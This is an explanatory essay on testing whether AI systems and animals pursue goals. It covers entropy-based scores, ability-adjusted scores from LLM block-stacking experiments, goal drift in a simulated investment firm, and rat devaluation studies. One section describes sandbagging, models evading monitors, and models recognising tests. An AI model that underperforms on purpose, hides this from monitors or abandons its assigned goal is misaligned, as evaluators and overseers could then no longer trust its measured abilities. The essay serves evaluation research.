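One alternative to these choices is to admit every possible program as a device and give shorter programs more weight, but some devices would then contain a planner and a goal. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device would add at most the length of the planner to the description, so evidence for agency could never exceed a fixed limit. Penalising slow programs weakens this effect, but if the penalty ignores the time agents spend planning, everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. In practice, testers need to check that the rules do not contain goals, since a rule such as "Work out the shortest route to the square and follow it" restates the goal hypothesis.

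### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use random choice as the standard of comparison from the start. Like Orseau and colleagues, they begin from Dennett's interpretationism. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement that a goal brings to predictions of what the system does, compared with guessing all options equally often. For a policy π and a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number for how well it satisfies the goal,

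MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π^maxent(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here D is a decision, Pa_D is the information the system bases it on, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and the maximum is over a family of model policies π^maxent. For each level of success possible in the environment, the family contains the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. A tester who uses this family assumes nothing about the system except the goal and how well the system achieves it.

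When the system can observe the full state of its environment, these policies are *softly optimal*. They choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where an option's value includes what is likely to follow from it. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy concentrates on the best options. To find β, MacDermott and colleagues raise it when the system achieves more utility than the model policy and lower it when the system achieves less. The β at which the two utilities are equal gives the best predictions.

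In a single choice between two options, suppose the one that reaches the goal has utility +1 and the other has utility −1. If a system chooses the goal option 90% of the time, the best-fitting β is ln 3, or about 1.1, which makes the model policy choose it 90% of the time too. The average log-probability of the system's choices is then 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.693 for random guessing. The system's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). A system that always chooses the goal option scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, scores 0.19. A system that chooses the goal option 60% of the time scores only 0.02, and a random one scores zero.

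This is close to what minimal rationality requires. The measure allows imperfect pursuit, and a system that makes some appropriate moves by chance gets no credit for them if it makes as many inappropriate ones. But the measure also gives 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because a goal that a system reliably thwarts predicts its behaviour as well as one it reliably pursues. MacDermott and colleagues mention a fix, making the score negative if the system does worse than random. Testers who want to attribute goals should use it, since a mouse that always runs away from cheese fails Cherniak's general condition for wanting it.

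Scores from a limited number of runs can be too high if the tester fits β to the same runs. For example, a random system that happens to choose the goal option in 7 of 10 trials will score 0.08 instead of zero. MacDermott and colleagues call the estimate from observed runs unbiased, but this is true only for a fixed β. Fitting β on some runs and scoring others avoids the problem. The maximum score increases with the number of decisions and options, so raw scores from different tasks aren't comparable.

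A high score still doesn't show that the goal predicts behaviour better than a simpler rule. To test that, the tester has to replace the random guesser with the rule. If the rule gives the goal option a probability of 0.7, a system that chooses that option 90% of the time provides average evidence for the goal of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12 nats, per decision. That is less than a third of the 0.37 nats it provides when the comparison is with random choice. Over ten decisions, the evidence favours the goal by about 3.2 to 1, the same ratio as in the earlier example with one slip.

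If testers don't know what the goal might be, they search a class of utility functions and report the highest score they find. For example, a content recommender may be trying to influence its users' preferences in an unknown direction. The search may miss the best function, so the result is a lower bound on the highest score in the class.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions of the method in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which the goal is at the far end of a row of cliff squares and wind sometimes pushes the system toward the cliff. When the method was given the goal, optimal policies scored 37.8 nats for a goal of one square, 21.4 for two, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four. Larger goals are easier to reach, so reaching one is weaker evidence that the system was trying to. When the method had to search for the goal, the score stayed between 32 and 36 nats. The policies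 always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal containing only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the goal they were optimal for.

In another experiment, policies acted at random with probability ε and optimally otherwise. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to only 2.4 at ε = 0.1, which is surprisingly low for a system that acts optimally nine times out of ten, and to 0.20 at ε = 0.5. This is probably because softly optimal policies make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, whereas these policies were as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. When the method could choose the utility function, the score at ε = 0.1 was 26.1, so some other goal predicted the behaviour far better than the true one. The method therefore measures imperfect pursuit of a goal properly only if the system's mistakes match the model's assumptions. A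 tester could check this by scoring the same runs under a model of each kind of mistake.

The goal also has to be defined over variables that the actions affect, such as the figure's position. Any system without randomness gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes, so we would learn very little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text.

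### Many goals, one pattern of behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour, and its results limit any such test. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell acknowledged in 2000, in the paper that introduced the problem, that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that this remains true even with unlimited data. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, such as whether every reward is doubled, and MEG ignores it. Other differences matter but can be tested. For example, an agent that wants to open a door and one that wants to reach the square beyond it make the same moves as far as the door, but a layout with a gap elsewhere in the wall separates them.

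*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits a system into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into actions, and proves that any reward function fits any behaviour given a suitable planner. Suppose a figure moves to a certain square in each layout tested. It may plan well and want to reach the square, or it may want to stay away from the square and always choose the worst way of doing so. It may look only one move ahead and find each move rewarding in itself, or its planner may produce these moves whatever the reward. Testing it in more layouts cannot settle which explanation is right.

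Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the strange combinations. They measure the simplicity of something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running a planner on a reward function produces the system's policy, so the two together can't be much simpler than the policy. The last two combinations need only a few instructions on top of the policy itself, so they are among the simplest available. The perverse planner needs little more than two minus signs added to the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about planners or rewards, which no observation could supply.

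Cherniak's conditions can serve as such an assumption. A system that wanted to stay away from the square but always went there would attempt none of the actions appropriate to that desire, so the conditions exclude the perverse planner. If a planner ignores rewards, we have no reason to mention a goal. The system that enjoys each of its moves passes Cherniak's test because it always does what it wants, but a tester can exclude it by considering only goals that concern outcomes. These exclusions come from a view about what wanting something involves, not from evidence about the system's moves. Someone who rejects that view, as Smithies and colleagues do for belief, could reject the exclusions too.

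Assuming too much rationality is also a mistake. *Goal-directedness*, a forum essay on how to define the term, gives the example of a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water. "It wants to be in the trap" predicts the wasp's path better than "it wants sugar". Similarly, a weak chess player who usually loses may look as if they are trying to lose. The essay proposes adding the agent's limits to the explanation, such as how many positions it can examine, what it knows and what it falsely believes. Cherniak's theory of feasible inferences serves the same purpose, but either could be used to excuse any failure. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore begins with capability tests, which the next section covers.

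Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no practical model of how people turn preferences into behaviour will ever be completely accurate. They cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which inaccurate models led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models led to smaller ones. The same is probably true of AI systems. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its being a rational agent with beliefs and a goal, rather than comparing predictions. But those dynamics can be equally consistent with a rule, so the check can't show which explanation is better.

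### Coarse goals and other agents

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that "goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively". They imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering looks the same as an optimal search. They then imagine a black hole in place of the cheese. It swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, so pursuing the hole and ignoring it also look the same. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, which covers the maze without cheese. But because zero is the only possible score there, it isn't evidence about what the mouse wants. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goal-directedness. Running the planner control on the same layouts would show whether a higher score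 was possible.

A second objection is that the same goal can be described at many levels of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or just to stop being hungry. Each description can be refined without end, and replacing a word with a near-synonym, such as "obtain" with "own", creates further candidates. In CliffWorld, the search found a narrower goal than the one the policies were optimal for. A tester can separate any two descriptions by finding a situation in which they call for different actions, such as swapping the piece of cheese for another, but can't do this for all of them. A claim about the goal should therefore be no more specific than the tests support. For example, if the marked square never moves, the tester can't tell whether the system wants to be on the marked square or at that location.

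The third difficulty arises when there are several agents. Two mice smell the cheese and race for it. Mouse B sees mouse A heading the wrong way. A might be bluffing or might just have a poor sense of smell. B's best move depends on which is true, and A's may depend on how B will interpret A's behaviour. To work out what a rational mouse would do, the tester has to assume something about how each mouse models the other, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore propose studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many agents, without specifying goals in advance.

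Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score describes the fit between a system and a set of hypotheses. But the score isn't arbitrary, because anyone who uses the same goals, rules and layouts will get the same answer. They accept that the measures can be useful if users state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. This is quite feasible for a single figure on a grid, but it may be impossible to calculate what the goal predicts for a language-model agent negotiating with others.

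### What behaviour reveals about new situations

Past behaviour may not determine what a system will do next, even if its goal is known and it is perfectly rational. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for a system that chooses the best decision according to its internal model of the world. They assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment, and that the observer can see those effects.

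In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Among the training patients, 60% do well on treatment 1 and 40% on treatment 0, so the AI prefers treatment 1. Some new patients also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues give two models of the disease that agree exactly about the training patients but differ about the new ones. On the first model, 80% of the new patients would do well on treatment 1 and 20% on treatment 0. On the second, 40% would do well on treatment 1 and 80% on treatment 0. An AI with the first model will therefore choose treatment 1 and an AI with the second will choose treatment 0, but we can't tell from an AI's past behaviour which model it has.

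Observation still narrows the possibilities. In this example, the AI's expected advantage for treatment 1 must lie between −0.4 and +0.8, compared with −1 to +1 without any data. This range includes zero, so an observer can't rule out either choice. Only 40% of the training patients had the blood pressure that the new drug produces. If more than two-thirds had had it, and the results at each blood pressure level had been the same, Bellot and colleagues' formula would have put the whole range above zero, and the observer could have ruled out treatment 0. Seeing the system in more environments also narrows the range. If the system knows that something has changed, but nobody has specified how, an observer can't rule anything out from its past behaviour.

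The bounds can also allow for imperfect rationality. If a system reliably avoids an option only when another is clearly better, the observer needs a correspondingly larger advantage before ruling the worse option out. Uncertainty about the goal weakens the predictions more. If the AI pursues its own notion of health, and this agrees with the doctors' notion at least 90% of the time when a patient does well by their measure, treatment 1's advantage could be as low as −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions are related, the data can't help predict what the AI will choose.

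Suppose every practice layout on the grid had a locked door. One system learns that the key is needed to get through the door, and another learns that the figure must be carrying the key when it reaches the square. Both have the goal of completing the level, and both make the same moves in practice. When the tester opens a gap in the wall, the first system goes straight through and the second still fetches the key. The second system's detour looks like the fixed rule "key, door, square", but it is appropriate given what that system believes. A tester can distinguish a mistaken belief from a fixed rule by stating in the text that the key only opens the door, or by including practice layouts in which the figure can reach the square without the key.

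## Telling lack of pursuit from lack of ability

Even a tester who knows what a system believes can misread its failures. Suppose the figure on the grid seldom reaches the marked square. The system may be unable to work out a route that includes the key, or it may be able to but not do so. Only the second failure counts against attributing the goal, because Cherniak's conditions require only inferences that are feasible for the particular agent. Both failures can produce the same task score, so the tester has to measure the system's abilities separately.

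### Scoring pursuit against ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities to achieve the goal in its instructions. (Maximum entropy goal-directedness doesn't make this separation, since a system that tries hard but often fails gets a low score.) Their formula is

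GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

R is the return, a number that measures how well a run went, such as the height of a tower. E[R_π] is the model's average return, and E[R_π₀] is the average return from random actions. The maximum is over all policies with the model's level of the relevant abilities, so it is the highest average return the model could get by using those abilities fully. A score of 1 means the model uses them fully, 0 means it does no better than random, and a negative score means it does worse. A score above 1 means the tester has underestimated the model's abilities.

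Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two of four blocks, whose heights are random numbers between 5 and 10 cm. Towers of two random blocks average 15 cm. Model A measures blocks well enough that it could average 17.0 cm, the same as always using the two tallest blocks, but its towers average 16.5 cm. It scores (16.5 − 15) / (17.0 − 15) = 0.75. Model B measures badly and could average only 16.0 cm, which it does. It scores (16.0 − 15) / (16.0 − 15) = 1.0, although its towers are lower than A's. A benchmark that compared both models with a perfect builder would give A 0.75 and B only 0.5.

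The result depends heavily on how accurate the ceiling is. If model B could have reached 16.2 cm, its score would drop from 1.0 to 0.83.

A score of 1 is close to Cherniak's pragmatic rationality, and having a goal requires much less than that. Model A's score of 0.75 is therefore no reason to deny that it has the goal of building a tall tower. A tester who applies minimal criteria should check whether the score is reliably above zero and whether a simpler rule would produce the same score.

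### The block-building experiments

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind. In a text-based world of three, four or five blocks, each model wrote actions, such as measuring a block or stacking one block on another, and a program returned the result of each. Measurements had random errors with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues told the models about these errors in the instructions, which set no limit on the number of measurements.

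There were four main tasks, each with subtasks that measured the abilities it needed.

| Main task | What the model had to do | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimate the height of one block |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower tower is as high as possible, and state the answer | List possible arrangements, work out their heights, pick the best one |
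| Plan and Execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers, while 20% of actions go wrong at random and 20% of replies include a distracting passage from Wikipedia | The three above, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

The researchers then used a simulation to predict how well each model would do if it used its abilities fully. For Information Gathering, the simulation takes the blocks from one of the model's actual runs. It adds an error to each block's true height, drawn from the errors the model made in the height-estimation subtask. It then picks the two blocks that now look tallest and records their true combined height. The average over 10,000 repetitions is the model's ceiling. Two random blocks from the same set provide the baseline, so a model gets no credit for having received tall blocks. For the other tasks,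 the simulation also uses the number of arrangements the model listed and its mistakes in evaluating, picking and building them.

Each model did 30 runs of every task and subtask for each number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored as the most goal-directed. They seemed to fall slightly short of 1 on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the difference was too small to be certain. Most of the other models clearly failed to use their full abilities on some tasks, even though five blocks can form two towers in only 15 ways.

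Measuring was the most common weakness. Every model took significantly fewer measurements of each block when it needed the height for a larger task than when estimating the height was the whole task. Single measurements are unreliable. If one block is 8 cm high and another is 7 cm, a model that measures each once will get their order wrong about 17% of the time. With four measurements of each, the figure falls to 3%. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then went ahead without them and built towers that were not the best available.

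Other results also show a difference between having an ability and using it. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a given arrangement almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on that task, yet scored very high because they made similar mistakes on the subtasks.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Everitt and colleagues compared this ranking with results from a separate test, in which a tower of 15 blocks fell at a preset height and the model could rebuild it or give up. The ranking was similar except for the Gemini models.

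Encouragement had only a modest effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance in Information Gathering. Adding a line to the instructions telling the model to "really go for it" raised performance, while adding one saying that its answer didn't matter lowered it, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model remained far below its predicted ceiling.

Language models often perform worse as the text they have to process gets longer, which could also explain the shortfall. To check, the researchers led the three Gemini models through the measurements block by block in one long conversation, and only then asked for a tower. Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes did worse this way than when given the whole task at once, but the models generally did better, so length wasn't the main cause. However, the models also no longer had to decide when to measure, which may take ability too.

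### What the ceiling assumes

The method assumes that the model can see how the subtasks fit together. If it can't, a low score may be due to poor planning. Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always understood that they had to measure the blocks before stacking them. On the tasks with two towers, some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

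A more serious problem is that the subtasks may not show a model's full ability. Everitt and colleagues assume that a short subtask requires less goal-directedness than a long task, which is plausible. But they also use the number of measurements in the height-estimation subtask as a separate indicator of goal-directedness, and the models again came in a similar order. The subtask therefore measures effort as well as ability. A model that always stops after three measurements will have a low ceiling, reach it and score 1.0, even if it could easily have taken 20. To reduce this problem, a tester can supply 20 measurements in the subtask and ask only for the estimate. (More measurements aren't always a sign of more effort, since the weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action.)

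If a model also holds back on the subtasks, its true score is lower than the measured one, so a high score is weaker evidence than a low one.

The simulation also treats mistakes on different subtasks as independent. Suppose the model controlling the figure on the grid finds the key in 95% of layouts, plans a correct route in 90% and carries out a given route in 90%. If its mistakes are independent, it should succeed in 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 77% of layouts. That rate would be 90% if the mistakes overlap as much as possible, and 75% if no two fall on the same layout. If the model actually succeeds in 70% of layouts, and random moves almost never succeed, its score could be anything from 0.78 to 0.93, depending on the overlap. Testing every subtask on the same layouts would show how far the mistakes overlap.

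A model may also have goals other than the one in its instructions. Developers may train models to answer briefly and finish promptly, which would give a model a reason to measure less. Its behaviour could then be appropriate to its desires as a whole, even though it neglects the given goal. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal that saves energy while looking for food, and they claim to measure only pursuit of the given goal.

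The researchers excluded runs that a model hadn't finished after about 100 steps, which happened occasionally with the smaller models. Some of these runs may have shown the lack of persistence they were looking for. They also left out reasoning models, which often made up the program's replies instead of waiting for them. The tests ran in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

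Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments on newer models. The closest later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on navigating grids. The model's performance depended on the grid's difficulty but not on changes irrelevant to the goal, as one would expect if its failures came from limited ability. It also coped with grids that required intermediate goals, such as fetching something first. But goal-like objects unrelated to the task influenced its moves, which limited ability explains less well.

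### Keeping to a goal over time

A system may pursue its goal at first and later stop. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this *goal drift* in a simulated investment firm. A language-model agent managed the firm's portfolio. Its system prompt (its standing instructions) gave it a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some stocks suited this goal and others suited a competing one, such as maximising profit. Over time, the agent received news of more profitable rivals and emails from dissatisfied investors, none of which directly told it to change its goal.

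The researchers compared each run with a baseline run in which the same model had the same goal but no such pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The baseline shows that the model can pick suitable stocks, so it serves the same purpose as the ceiling in the block experiments. However, the researchers counted any negative difference as zero before averaging over 20 pairs of runs. A model whose difference was +0.1 in half of the pairs and −0.1 in the rest would get a drift score of 0.05, even though its average difference was zero.

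When the system prompt only stated that the goal was profit, all four models drifted a long way over 30 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had drift scores between 0.5 and 0.6, while the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9. Lack of ability can't easily explain why the more capable models drifted further. They may have taken the emails as evidence of what the firm really wanted, so their choices could have been appropriate given their beliefs. When the prompt added that profit was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore emissions, drift almost disappeared.

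It returned in runs where the agent first had to pursue profit until the firm controlled a certain amount of money, and then minimise emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, some of which began with 64 quarters of pursuing profit and ran to more than 90,000 tokens.

All the models were worse at selling unsuitable stocks than at avoiding buying new ones. The baseline can't show whether this was due to lack of ability, because the agent starts with no stocks to sell. Arike and colleagues present evidence that the growing complexity of the portfolios wasn't the explanation. A subtask in which the agent only has to sell a named group of stocks would have been a more direct check.

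To find the cause of drift, the researchers replaced the record of the profit phase with a single meaningless message of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so the distance between the goal and the later decisions wasn't the main problem. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of these replies, and the models that had drifted most before tended to drift most again. This suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern of their earlier replies, as the text explanation predicts. Most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

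*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used a score that can return to zero if the agent corrects itself. If the agent has invested its whole budget, the score is the fraction in unsuitable stocks. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted under pressure over 30 quarters.

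The result changed when GPT-4o mini drifted first and a newer model then took over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. In the version where the goal changed after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 did so consistently. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

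Part of this failure came from the prompt's wording. GPT-5 mini struggled to keep to the goal when the prompt didn't state that the budget included stocks it already held, but kept to it consistently when the prompt made this explicit. A tester using only the vaguer prompt would have taken a misunderstanding for a lack of pursuit. The setting also mattered. Most of the models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift when they had to order patients in a simulated emergency room. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio.

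If a system pursues a goal only when its transcript contains no bad examples, the goal still predicts what the system will do in a fresh session. For an agent that works for days or takes over from another agent, the tester should also include runs that start badly. In a control run, the tester can give the same agent the same starting position without the transcript that led to it. If the agent recovers only in the control run, it had the ability to recover, and the transcript caused the failure in the original run.

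### Systems that hold back or recognise the test

So far the errors in the ceiling have been accidental, but a system might also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. Suppose a system could reach 17.0 cm in the tower task and falls 1 cm short wherever it holds back. Its score then depends on where it holds back.

| Where the system holds back | Measured ceiling (cm) | Average tower (cm) | Score |
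|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 17.0 | 17.0 | 1.0 |
| Main task only | 17.0 | 16.0 | 0.5 |
| Subtasks only | 16.0 | 17.0 | 2.0 |
| Both | 16.0 | 16.0 | 1.0 |

Only the score of 2.0 is obviously wrong. A system that holds back everywhere gets the same result as model B, which measured badly even though it used its full ability. A system that holds back only on the main task seems to pursue its goal weakly, but it may be consistently pursuing a different goal.

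Reading a system's chain of thought may not reveal whether it is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform on evaluations without its monitors detecting it. The tests pushed the model to evade monitoring, so they show that it can do this but don't show whether it tends to do so unprompted. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor.

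A system that recognises a test could hold back, try harder than usual, or ignore consequences that it takes to be unreal. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. Each model answered up to five questions about each of 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, such as whether the transcript's purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. The transcript's score was the fraction of answers that pointed to a test. A model's result was the probability that a random evaluation would score higher than a random transcript of real use, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three main developers did best in its family.

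These figures show what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, assuming the models answer honestly. They didn't measure whether models act on what they recognise.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues that compared how often models comply with requests when they seem to be under observation and when they don't. Only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than one percentage point. Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 recognised tests and reasoned about how it would be graded, but saw only modest effects on its behaviour. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one frontier model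 because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

Counting such mentions gives an incomplete picture. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but it also found, when assessing Claude Mythos 5, that the model didn't always say so when it was aware of being tested. Menon and colleagues saw some mentions of testing in their own transcripts. They suggest that suspicion of a test may be why several models followed a user's request that contradicted the system prompt, since a model that suspects a test might try to show that it is flexible. This is only a hypothesis, but it illustrates how a system could appear to abandon one goal because it is pursuing another.

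Test recognition distorts the goal-directedness score most when it affects the subtasks and the main task differently. A question that asks only for the height of a block may look more like a test than a building project does. A tester can have the model rate transcripts of both, using Li and colleagues' questions, and rewrite whichever is easier to recognise as a test. If the model recognises both equally and tries equally hard on each, the score may be accurate for tests but wrong for real use.

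The tester can look for deliberate underperformance by checking whether the model's mistakes fit its abilities. In the height-estimation subtask, the program records every measurement the model receives. If the model's estimates are often far from the average of those measurements, but it averages similar numbers correctly in other contexts, lack of ability is a poor explanation. The tester should also try several wordings of the subtasks, use one set of runs to choose the wording that gives the best reliable performance, and measure the model's ceiling with that wording on another set. This can expose a system that holds back inconsistently, but not one that holds back to the same degree everywhere.

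## Changing what an outcome is worth and what an action brings about

A system that acts to bring about an outcome should stop when the outcome loses its value or the action no longer produces it. A habit, by contrast, should persist in both cases. Psychologists used this difference to test whether rats press levers in order to get food. The same tests suit AI systems because the results don't depend on what the subject says about itself.

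### Reasons without language

In his 2006 chapter "Minimal Rationality," Fred Dretske used the phrase for a different requirement from Cherniak's. He asked only that a creature do things for reasons, which may be bad ones. The content of the creature's thought, meaning what the thought is about, must explain what the creature does. It isn't enough for the thought to be one of the causes. Dretske's earlier work illustrates the difference with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant.

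In another of Dretske's examples, a bird eats a monarch butterfly, vomits, and from then on avoids everything that looks like a monarch, including the harmless viceroy. Learning has given an internal state control over the bird's movements because that state signals monarchs. So the bird flies away from a viceroy because it takes the butterfly for a monarch. This explanation leaves open whether the bird expects anything to follow from its action. A rat that presses a lever out of pure habit whenever a light comes on also has an internal state that gained control because of what it signals. Some habits may therefore meet Dretske's standard.

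Kacelnik (2004) separates three meanings of rationality in *The tribulations of Rationality in Philosophy, Economics and Biology*. Philosophers and psychologists mean a process of adopting beliefs for appropriate reasons. Economists consider only choices, and call them rational if they maximise some expected utility. Biologists mean behaviour that promotes survival and reproduction. Starlings walk to food that is very close and fly to food farther away, which gains them the most energy. This makes them rational in the economic and biological senses, whether or not they reason about the choice.

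Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, object that the economic and biological senses of rationality are too broad. An addict who takes as much of a drug as possible would be economically rational, and any successful plant would be biologically rational. A tester has the same reason to look beyond good choices, since a system that looks up routes in a stored table also chooses well.

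*Making sense of animals*, by Hurley, offers a more testable criterion. She holds that an agent can act for its own reasons if it can try different means to one end and use one means for different ends. It need not be able to reason this way about everything. A monkey that sees A dominate B and B dominate C might work out that A dominates C, yet be unable to work out which of three trees has the most fruit. Hurley calls such abilities islands of practical rationality. Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson found an apparent example in chimpanzees. They let a chimpanzee point to one of two dishes of sweets, then gave that dish to another chimpanzee. The chimpanzees kept pointing to the fuller dish and losing it, but did much better when numerals replaced the sweets.

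Language models often behave differently when someone rewords a request, which Goldstein and Levinstein count against their having goals. On Hurley's view, the model may instead have a reason that works only in some settings. But it must still show some flexibility within those settings. If it handles only the exact cases it has practised, and can't put a familiar means to a new end, then a rule describes its behaviour as well as a reason does.

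Hurley also requires that the agent be able to make mistakes. A thermostat adjusts what it does to reach a target temperature, but no fact determines whether it has pursued one target badly or another target well. She suggests that more complex control, together with a function from evolution, may be enough to make mistakes possible, though she admits she has no conclusive argument. Training might give an AI system such a function, but as with the reward for reaching the marked square, it may be unclear which of several functions the training gave it.

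Proust (2006), in *Rationality and metacognition in non-human animals*, objects more radically that studies of animals should not start from beliefs and desires. She points out that the human brain produces actions by two routes. One involves structures used in language and allows planning, while the other triggers quick responses based on past reward and punishment and tends to ignore context. Someone who acts by the quick route may not notice, or may invent a reason afterwards. Proust argues that everyday psychology is therefore incomplete even for people. She prefers to define rationality as a control system's disposition to use cognition to stay viable. This definition is difficult to apply to a program that has no life to maintain, but her two routes show that one creature can produce the same movement in two ways, and that asking it may not reveal which it used.

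### A belief and a desire that an experimenter can change

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson made this kind of agency testable in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). On their account, an action is intentional only if it depends on a belief that the action causes an outcome and on a desire for that outcome. An experimenter can test for the belief by changing whether the action causes the outcome, and for the desire by changing what the outcome is worth.

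Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the belief criterion. Hurley describes rats that have learned where food arrives and go there to wait for it. They still go there when doing so prevents the food from coming. By contrast, they press a lever less once pressing no longer produces food.

Chicks failed more strikingly in a 1986 experiment by Wayne Hershberger. He put hungry chicks in a runway with a familiar food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as fast. If a chick ran 10 cm toward the cup, the cup moved 20 cm away, so the gap grew by 10 cm. Running 10 cm away from the cup shrank the gap by the same amount. The chicks therefore had to run away from the food to reach it, but they kept running toward it.

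In an ordinary runway, these chicks would have seemed to run to the cup in order to eat. The experiment shows that their running didn't depend on a belief about its effect. They may still have wanted the food but been unable to hold back a response that was already in place. A thermostat fails in the same way. If someone connects it to a cooler instead of a heater, it will switch the cooler on when the room is cold and leave it running as the room gets colder.

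### Devaluation and contingency degradation

The standard test of the desire criterion is *outcome devaluation*, in which the experimenter makes an outcome worthless after the animal has learned to work for it. Adams and Dickinson reported the best-known version in 1981. They gave hungry rats two kinds of food pellet, one for pressing a lever and the other for free. Then, with the lever out of reach, they repeatedly let the rats eat one kind and gave them an injection that made them ill, until the rats refused that kind. For some rats this was the kind they had worked for, and for others it was the free kind. When the lever was returned, pressing it no longer delivered pellets, and the rats that had come to dislike the pellets they had worked for pressed it less than the others did.

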